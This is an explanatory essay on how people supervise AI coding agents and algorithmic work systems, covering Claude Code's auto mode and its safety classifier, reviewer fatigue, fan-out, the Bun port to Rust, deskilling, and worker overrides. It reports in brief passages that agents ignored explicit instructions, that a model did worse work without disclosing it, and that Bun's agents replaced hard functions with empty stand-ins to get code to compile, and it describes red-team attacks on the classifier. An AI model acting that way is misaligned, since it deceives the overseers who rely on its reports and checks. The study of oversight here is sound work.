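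When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user starts getting the prompts again.

Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment but weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a separate trial, the safety organisation Apollo Research built attacks to get past the classifier, whose miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

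According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. The developer still directs the work, but she no longer checks most of the agent's steps unless she changes the setting.

### Why plans get more scrutiny than commands

Before it starts work, Claude Code can also present a plan that describes in ordinary language what it will do. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but other research suggests some reasons.

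A developer can compare a plan with what she wanted, whereas a command often doesn't show its effects. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. They give the example of an agent that runs "cargo build", a routine command for assembling a program, in a project that contains a malicious component. The prompt shows two innocent-looking words, while the component copies the developer's private login key and alters her settings. She could study that prompt for an hour without learning any of this. In the terms used by Sterz and colleagues, she has the causal power to refuse but lacks epistemic access. (The 1,053 testers don't have this excuse, because their command was clearly dangerous.)

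Developers also have time to read plans because plans are much rarer than commands. A task may need one plan and a hundred commands. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in. In its survey of 21 experienced users, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones.

Rejecting a plan also saves much more work than refusing a single command, and after a refusal the agent may find another way to do the same thing. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) put effort into plans because they would rather fix a design than repair finished code.

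The 39 per cent doesn't show how many mistakes people caught, because people also reject plans when they change their minds or want to add a detail, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were faulty. A good plan also doesn't guarantee good work. Some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees judged the agent's work by reading its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Zhong and colleagues counted 38 reports in which an agent ignored explicit instructions, so that assumption is sometimes wrong.

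### Before, during and after the work

Prompts and plans are only part of how developers oversee agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues spoke to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They identified four forms of oversight:

- *A priori control* means setting limits before the work starts, for example by listing files the agent may never delete.
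- *Co-planning* means drafting the plan with the agent and splitting the task into small pieces.
- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary.
- *Post hoc review* means checking and correcting the finished code.

The interviewees talked most about reviewing finished code and rarely watched an agent as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Agents now run longer, and a developer may have several going at once, which limits how closely she can follow any of them.

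Usage data suggest that people change their methods as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

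Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions may have risen partly because users who stop approving every action can no longer object at the next prompt and have to interrupt instead. Many interruptions also don't catch mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favourable, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even they let about 91 per cent of turns run without interruption.

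Users mostly object to a coding agent's work after it has stopped. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns but pushed back in 45.7 per cent, for example by correcting its work or reporting that something had failed. Users who wait until the agent has stopped can still get a bad edit fixed, but they can't prevent a deletion.

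The same logs show some of the mistakes that got through. Baumann and colleagues used a scanning program to look for security flaws in code that developers had committed, or saved to the project's official record. Where the agent had written at least 99 per cent of the code, it introduced about 3.8 times as many flaws per line as code that people wrote themselves. We don't know how many other flaws the developers removed first, so we can't work out a catch rate from this. In those sessions, developers kept 65 per cent of the agent's lines, compared with 56 per cent when they shared the writing with it. Baumann and colleagues say this could mean that the code was better or that users checked it less. Given the extra flaws, lighter checking seems more likely, unless the projects were very different.

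Developers also take shortcuts when they review finished code. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that they skimmed it, treated passing tests as proof of correctness, and trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about. One developer had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some tasks without disclosing it. Such errors are hard for the person in charge to see because the result can pass for an honest attempt.

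### What developers say about their own checking

Developers' accounts of how they answer prompts are more favourable than the experiment's results. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default.

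Over three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But only one tester in seven in the experiment stopped a clearly dangerous command, which suggests that people don't reliably do this. The comparison is loose because the survey and the experiment drew on different people, but people find it hard to notice their own lapses of attention. A third of respondents admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said he wouldn't read anything with three hours left before a deadline.

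Another survey shows that developers who review their agents' code carefully don't necessarily check the agents' actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the rest, the share was 67 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review can't make up for careless approvals, because an agent that reads a password file or wipes a database may leave no trace in the code it hands over.

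Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The association remained when Wu and colleagues took account of how much people used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

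Developers who inspected "diffs", which show which lines of code have changed, less often approved destructive commands or access to secret files without checking. They may simply be more careful people. All of these answers are self-reported, and neither survey used a representative sample.

### An agent that runs errands

People did better in an experiment on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The participants were ordinary users from outside the software industry rather than professionals checking work in their own field, so the results may not apply to radiologists or auditors, for example.

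Eleven of the 18 actions the agent attempted were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unnecessary actions, more than four times the rate at which the testers caught dangerous commands.

Two design differences may explain much of the gap. Seven of the 18 prompts were bad, so Yan's participants never saw a long run of harmless ones that might have made them less careful. The prompts also described each action in plain language, with the amount of money or the recipient, so nobody had to work out what a command would do.

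The two figures don't measure quite the same thing either. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but some participants may have let such actions through because they welcomed them, which isn't the same as missing a mistake. Of those asked to approve each action, 88 per cent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21 per cent let it post publicly that they were travelling.

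Participants spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. A warehouse picker with a target of 450 items an hour also has eight seconds for each item, but Yan's participants could have taken longer.

A second group of 44 people had help. A model allowed eight of the actions by itself and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The participants approved 46 per cent of the overreach anyway. The software had picked out every problem, and nearly half of them still went through. The prompts described each action without advising for or against it, so a clearer warning might have changed some answers. (A third group wrote its own rules in advance and blocked even less, which bears on how to redesign approval steps.)

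### A person and a machine together

Earlier research also found that adding a person to a good AI system often fails to improve it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance on tasks that involved making a decision and improve it on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person usually made the result worse.

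The average team therefore fell short of the highest level of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, where a person and a system do better together than either does alone. The experiments predate today's coding agents, so they can only suggest what to expect. But judging a command is a decision, and in Anthropic's experiment the software was much better at it than the testers.

Of the 1,053 commands in Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, the testers rejected 6 that auto mode allowed, and both stopped another 137. If either could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for auto mode alone. But if auto mode's blocks held only when a person agreed, they would have stopped just 137, or 13 per cent. This assumes that people who knew auto mode had objected would answer as the testers did without knowing.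 A warning would probably make people more careful, though nearly half the overreach that the model referred to Yan's participants still went ahead.

The testers also caught few of the commands that auto mode missed. They rejected 6 of the 116, or about 5 per cent, which is below their own average. Whatever made those commands hard for the software to judge seems to have made them hard for people too, or at least for people who didn't know the project. A developer working on her own system knows which database holds the customer records and what she meant by "clean up", so she might recognise commands she hadn't consented to when a hired tester couldn't. That is probably the best argument for Anthropic's advice to review production changes in person, but the experiment didn't test it.

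## How much AI work can one person supervise?

A developer who no longer answers every prompt has time to run several coding agents at once. Robotics researchers met the same problem earlier, when they wanted one operator to control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once, and they estimate it from two times. One is how long the operator can leave a robot alone before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. The other is how long she spends on it each time she comes back. If she can leave it for *t* minutes and each check takes *c* minutes, the fan-out is

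(*t* + *c*) / *c*

Suppose a coding agent can work alone for 20 minutes and a developer takes five minutes to check its work. Each agent then needs five of every 25 minutes, a fifth of her time, so she can run five agents. If she cuts each check to one minute, each agent needs one minute in 21, and she can run 21. Better agents that could work alone for 40 minutes would help her less than shorter checks, because with five-minute checks she could run only nine.

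### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts checks but does not account for their quality. The table below uses invented rates: one stretch of work in ten contains a mistake, a five-minute check catches 80 per cent of mistakes, and a one-minute check catches 30 per cent.

| | Five-minute checks | One-minute checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 5 | 21 |
| Checks per hour | 12 | 60 |
| Mistakes per hour | 1.2 | 6 |
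| Mistakes caught | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| Mistakes let through | 0.24 | 4.2 |

With the shorter checks, the supervisor gets five times as much work out of the agents but lets through 17.5 times as many mistakes. This looks like a large improvement if judged by the formula alone.

The formula also leaves her no spare time, because five agents that each need a fifth of her time take up all of it. If something looks odd and one check takes 15 minutes instead of five, the other four agents each sit idle for ten minutes, a total of 40 minutes. The easiest way for her to avoid that delay is to skip the closer check.

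Olsen and Goodrich warn that the real limit is lower than the formula suggests, because checks take longer as the number of robots grows. The operator has to choose which robot to attend to, work out what it has been doing, plan its next step and turn the plan into instructions. They think the second step, which they call context acquisition, probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. If remembering what an agent was doing adds two minutes to each one-minute check, the developer can run seven agents rather than 21.

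Software can choose which robot a supervisor attends to next, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows a guard whichever camera has picked up the most movement, which in a windstorm may just be waving trees.

It is also hard to know how long a coding agent can be left alone. The simple robot in Olsen and Goodrich's main example stops when it hits an obstacle, so neglecting it only wastes time. A coding agent that has misunderstood its task may carry on for an hour, and its output may look like progress throughout. Benchmarks don't measure how long an agent can safely work unattended. One common measure, the "time horizon", is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that this is not a safe period to leave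 the system alone. A 50 per cent success rate is too low for many uses, and the time horizon measures how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent runs.

### Rare mistakes and fading attention

Even a reviewer with plenty of time tends to miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare, partly because warning signs are then more likely to be false alarms. Suppose that a warning sign, such as an edit to a file that the task didn't mention, appears in 80 per cent of faulty changes and 10 per cent of sound ones. If one change in five is faulty, 100 changes will include 16 faulty ones with the sign and eight sound ones with it, so two-thirds of the changes with the sign are faulty. If only one change in 100 is faulty, 1,000 changes will include eight faulty ones with the sign and 99 sound ones with it, so the sign is a false alarm about 12 times out of 13. A reviewer who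 stops for it every time soon learns to ignore it, and then she lets the eight faulty changes through. She also sees so few mistakes that she gets little practice at recognising them.

Attention also fades over time. Watching for something that hardly ever happens takes effort and brings no reward, so the mind drifts. This may partly explain why the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

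When an agent becomes more reliable, its reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes, though the result may still be safer. If the agent's mistakes fall from 100 to ten and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60 to 30 per cent, she will miss seven mistakes instead of 40. A company that assumes she still catches 60 per cent will expect her to miss four.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

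If a reviewer's attention gets used up, each decision a system sends them leaves less for the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this and found that sending a reviewer more decisions can make a system less safe. The result comes from a model, not a study of people.

Turan listed 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them hard to judge, and labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead unchecked.

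The reviewer makes no errors until she reaches her capacity, a set number of reviews. After that, her chance of catching a dangerous action drops by two percentage points with every review, until it reaches 20 per cent and stays there. With a capacity of 25, her chance of catching a dangerous action at the *n*th review is

1 − 0.02 × (*n* − 25)

for reviews 25 to 65. She catches 60 per cent at the 45th review and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions that it was safest to send her.

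| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she sees everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, the reviewer does more good if she doesn't see everything, because harmless actions use up her attention before a dangerous one arrives. Showing her a dangerous action is still always better than letting it through unseen, since she catches one in five even when she is exhausted. Putting all the extra actions at the back of the queue would prevent the harm in this model, but an agent in the middle of a task needs its answer immediately.

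The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, as Turan acknowledges. The curve is a guess that nobody has fitted to real reviewers, and it has no term for rest, so breaks do not improve the simulated reviewer's accuracy. It also assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes at first, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The percentages in the table are therefore much less informative than the pattern.

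The danger labels are also open to doubt, because Turan alone supplied them. When an AI model judged the same 125 actions while playing three different reviewers, the "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Some of the dangers the simulation counts as missed would be differences of opinion in a real office.

### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript applications. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner, who wrote the first version by hand, describes using AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Memory bugs had kept appearing in Bun, and Rust's compiler automatically rejects many of them. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and one engineer supervised the translation, which took 11 days in May 2026.

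Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an early version of an Anthropic model, so this is an employee's account of his company's product. Willison confirmed part of it by searching his own copy of Claude Code, where he found the names of 563 Rust files. This suggests that the new Bun was already running on a very large number of computers.

He could not have read all of the finished change, which added 1,009,272 lines. To do so within the 11 days, he would have had to read about 64 lines a minute without sleeping. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

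The fan-out formula suggests that Sumner couldn't have checked each agent's work separately either. About 64 agents were running at the peak. With one-minute checks, a person can run 64 agents only if each works alone for 63 minutes, and a minute isn't long enough to judge an hour of programming. But Sumner mostly supervised four workflows, each a loop of 16 agents that wrote, reviewed and corrected code. Four is manageable. If he could have left each workflow alone for an hour, for example, he would have had 20 minutes for each check.

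Software did most of the line-by-line checking. Bun already had a large set of tests written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux they make almost 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner reports that the port skipped or deleted none of the tests, and he made sure himself that they were running. The compiler also found about 16,000 errors, which the workflows divided among the agents.

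Two other agents reviewed each code change before it went into the project, with instructions to assume that it was wrong. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it. The compiler had accepted code that would have released the same piece of memory twice, but one of the reviewers found it.

When Sumner noticed a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions rather than the code. The agents, asked to get everything to compile, had begun replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to defend their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

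Before the agents began, he spent about three hours working out a translation guide with the model, and he tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. During the port he still read the workflows' output, compared much of the old and new code side by side, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, he had moved most of his effort from the task layer to the oversight layer.

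The port introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work, and the team has fixed them all. In one, the agents copied a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs it, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so the feature worked for developers but broke for users. In another, an agent put in a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit.

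Nineteen known mistakes is a small number for a million lines, and the new version also fixes 128 old bugs. But nobody knows how many mistakes the port still contains, so we can't calculate what share was caught. A translation is also unusually easy to check, because the old program gives the right answer in almost every case. A developer who asks for a new payment page has no old one to compare it with, so she would have to write most of the tests herself or trust an agent to write them.

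### Losing the skill to check

Sumner could judge the new code partly because he had written so much of the old code. People who supervise agents from the start of their careers won't have had that practice, and those who stop doing the work themselves may lose the skill they gained from it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay about industrial plants and other automatic systems. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when the machine fails. Taking over requires skill, but automation has removed the daily work that maintained it. The operator is also likely to be needed in unusual situations, so she may need more skill than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training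 operators.

Her argument is persuasive, but there is little direct evidence for it in work with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), concerns doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel.

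In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. From then on, whether the doctor had the tool's help depended on the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without the tool, and compared those from the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the tool arrived, to allow time for the doctors to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

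Before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After it arrived, when they worked without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The fall was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. When the doctors used the tool, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was no higher than their rate before it arrived.

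The study didn't randomise doctors' exposure to AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by itself. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly lean towards the explanation that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it.

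The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063. The doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, but advanced ones were too rare in the study to be sure.

Two other studies did not find a decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

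| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. But the results don't rule out a modest loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

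Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off once the tool is gone. This fits Osmani's idea of a change in habits. If so, a hospital that withdraws its tool has less to worry about than one that keeps it and expects its doctors to do just as well when it breaks down.

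A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors, like those in Poland, kept working both with and without it. Over three years and 4,712 patients, detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were good at it from the start seem to have improved. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide some loss of skill.

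## Can workers catch the mistakes of a system that directs them?

A doctor who relies on an AI tool may lose some of her skill because she does less of the work unaided. A warehouse picker directed by software still walks the aisles and handles the goods all day, so he doesn't lose skill in this way, and he often knows things about the building that the software lacks. But to catch the software's mistakes, he must notice that an instruction is wrong, be free not to follow it, and be able to report the mistake to someone who can change the system.

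The picker who found a collapsed pallet in aisle 14 saw the software's mistake at once. He lost 12 minutes against his target by not following the instruction, and unless somebody passed his report on, the software would send the next picker to the same aisle.

Anthropic could count how many of its planted commands the testers caught. The studies of workers under software mostly count the times when people did something other than what the software told them to do. That count includes both corrections and mistakes, and it leaves out everyone who carried out a wrong instruction.

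### Seeing that the instruction is wrong

In the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, software tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order. It tries to fill each box as fully as possible. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, usually by taking a larger box.

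They distinguish two reasons why packers deviate from the software's instructions. In an "information deviation", the packer has information that the software lacks and has a better solution. For example, the database may give the wrong height for a lamp, which the packer discovers when the lid won't close. In a "complexity deviation", the packer is unwilling or unable to carry out the instruction exactly. Eleven items may fit if she arranges them perfectly, but she takes a bigger box rather than work out how. Only the first kind is clearly a caught mistake, although one could argue that software is also mistaken if it ignores the time needed to work out the arrangement.

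Sun and colleagues then tested whether the software could learn from these departures. They trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and a new algorithm adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. Among the packages the model picked out, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

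The time saved is more convincing than the drop in departures. An algorithm can always reduce departures by matching workers' habits, and larger boxes use more material. But if packing also gets faster, the workers' choices probably reflected information that the original algorithm lacked.

Packers departed from the instructions for 58 of 1,000 packages. We don't know how many of those 58 instructions were wrong, or how many wrong instructions the packers followed for the other 942, so we can't calculate what share of the wrong instructions they caught.

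A packer discovers within seconds that a box is too small. A delivery driver can't judge a route so quickly, because a stop that seems out of order now may save time two hours later. Yet drivers depart from their assigned routes far more often than packers reject their assigned boxes. In an MIT project on soft-drink deliveries in Mexico and the United States, Li and Phillips found that 75 per cent of deliveries didn't follow the planned order. The departures weren't random, since a model could predict with 71 per cent accuracy in Mexico and 84 per cent in the United States whether a driver would deviate.

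Drivers sometimes have good reasons to change a planned route. They may avoid a street with a school on it in the morning, or visit an office when someone is there to sign. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) notes that such knowledge is hard to put into a formula. It also warns that a driver who changes the route may use more fuel or time, and that the new route may not match the order in which staff loaded the van. A driver can easily see the school traffic but not how much fuel or time the whole detour will take.

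Evidence from Shanghai suggests that couriers often plan their routes badly. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) used records of 1.4 million deliveries over six months to compute the fastest order of stops, and compared it with the order couriers chose. The predicted travel time of the couriers' routes was 54 per cent above the optimum at the median and 91 per cent above on average. Couriers favoured the closest stop, even when a longer first trip would have saved time overall. They did this more in rush hour and when they had many parcels left.

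In an invented example, a courier stands on a straight road with stops 1 kilometre to the east, 1.5 kilometres to the west and 4 kilometres to the east. If she always goes to the nearest remaining stop, each choice looks sensible when she makes it, but she travels 1 kilometre east, 2.5 west and 5.5 east, a total of 9. If she goes west first and then east, she travels 1.5, 2.5 and 3 kilometres, a total of 7.

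But the Shanghai study doesn't show that couriers were wrong to override their instructions. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul didn't know what guidance the couriers' phones gave them, so they compared the couriers' routes with optimal routes they had computed themselves. At the median, actual travel times were 51 per cent longer than predicted. The researchers take this as a sign that couriers had no better information about traffic than the model did. It could also mean that the model left something out, such as breaks or slow lifts, in which case the computed optimum would be too optimistic as well.

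### When the worker is wrong and the software is right

The best test of overrides comes from a car-parts retailer, where a tool recommended which products to remove from which stores and the company's merchants could overrule it. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15 per cent of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*).

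The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. They increased profits for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced them for mature and declining ones. A plausible explanation is that the tool has little sales data for a new product, so a merchant's knowledge of the trade is more useful. For an old product, the tool has years of data, and the merchant may be reluctant to let the product go.

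These merchants were not directed by AI. The company let them overrule a tool, and no scanner timed their work. If people with that much freedom override badly on average, we shouldn't assume that a hurried courier does it well. But the average doesn't show how many of the tool's mistakes the merchants caught. They may have caught most of them and still lost more money by overruling the tool when it was right than they saved by correcting its mistakes.

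In most of the other cases Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul review, workers also got worse results when they overrode the system. Radiologists who changed the order of their queue tended to do quick scans first and group similar ones together, which made them less productive. In one exception, a field experiment, people who stock vending machines often ignored the software's recommendations, and their results were no worse. They followed the software more when it took their beliefs into account.

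Profit and speed are also incomplete measures of whether a worker was right to override the system. If a picker refuses to climb an unsafe stack, his rate falls, and a productivity study would count the override as a loss.

### Being free to depart from it

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers about AI systems they used in their daily jobs. Six were doctors, who could reject their systems' advice as part of their normal work. Five were bank employees, who had to explain a system's loan decisions to customers. The other five were two crew members at chains, a supply chain analyst, a recruiting director and a marketing manager. In their jobs, following the system's output had become what everyone was expected to do.

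One crew member said that somebody came in once a week to check whether the staff were following the scheduling system. Another said that after these visits the staff complied for a while, then went back to doing what they preferred. The recruiting director was formally free to choose any candidate, but he said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

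So workers can follow the system without giving a reason, but they need one to depart from it. Five people can't show how common this is, but a simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose a picker suspects that his next instruction is wrong. If he departs from it and is right, he saves *b* minutes. If he departs and is wrong, he loses *d* minutes. Either way he spends *c* minutes explaining himself. He gains by departing only if the probability that the instruction is wrong is greater than

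(*c* + *d*) / (*b* + *d*)

If *b* and *d* are both ten minutes and nobody asks for an explanation, he should depart whenever he is more than 50 per cent sure. If the explanation takes five minutes, he needs to be more than 75 per cent sure. If he must still give that explanation, but only four of the ten minutes saved are his own and the rest go to colleagues, the threshold rises to 107 per cent, so he loses time by departing even when he is certain he is right. These numbers are invented, but time spent explaining does lower the score of a worker held to a rate, while a good part of the benefit usually goes to other people.

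The bank employees had even less discretion. Two branch managers described applicants whose bankruptcies had followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. The managers thought the system had not accounted for these circumstances, but it gave them few ways to record an exception or change the decision.

Nurses face a similar problem when a hospital requires a fixed response to an automated alert. In 2025 the Associated Press reported the case of Adam Hart, an emergency room nurse in Henderson, Nevada. The hospital's computer system flagged a new patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the hospital's protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid straight away. Hart realised that the patient was on dialysis, and failing kidneys can't get rid of that much fluid. He told the supervising nurse, who told him to follow the protocol. The patient got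 a slow infusion only because a nearby doctor stepped in.

Hart saw the problem in time and told the right person. The alert may have been correct, but the automatic step that followed it was dangerous, and neither he nor, apparently, his supervisor felt free to change it. We can't tell from one case that reached the news how often nurses are right when they disagree with an alert.

### Where pilots must follow the machine

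Giving workers less freedom is sometimes safer. The supply chain analyst whom Lee and colleagues interviewed complained that when coworkers ignored the system, it "breaks everything for everyone else". His point applies most strongly in aviation.

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which instructs the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other gets an instruction to descend. This works only if neither crew does the opposite of its instruction.

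On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the jet's crew to descend. Moments later the jet's collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, but the crew kept descending. The cargo crew followed their own TCAS instruction and descended too. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now state clearly that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

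The rule is justified in this case because the pilots have seconds to act, the system does one narrow job, and each crew's safety depends on what the other crew does. The controller also didn't know what instructions the pilots had received from the two systems. Few of these conditions apply to a warehouse route. A picker who goes round a blocked aisle may delay a colleague, but he has time to explain, and a wrong guess won't kill anyone. Even the pilots' rule has an exception for danger, which the picker's scanner lacks.

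### Orders people refuse

The mistakes discussed so far have been practical, but people may react differently when software tells them to do something unethical. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott tested this in four experiments with 1,701 participants in total (*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*). Participants were consistently less willing to follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This seems to be partly because they attributed less of a mind to the AI. Age and a general tendency to comply without dissent also affected the result.

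This is mildly encouraging, but it is probably weak evidence about error catching in a warehouse. An unethical instruction in an experiment is usually easier to recognise than a bad route. The participants also didn't depend on their AI supervisor for next month's shifts. A courier who expects deactivation if he refuses may obey an instruction that he would reject in a study.

Research on advice gives a less favourable picture. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Leib, Köbis and colleagues had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Advice that encouraged lying made people lie more, and AI-written advice had as much effect as advice written by a person, even when participants knew the source. The two findings are compatible, because people may resent an order from a machine and still accept its advice when the advice suits them.

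### Reaching someone who can change the system

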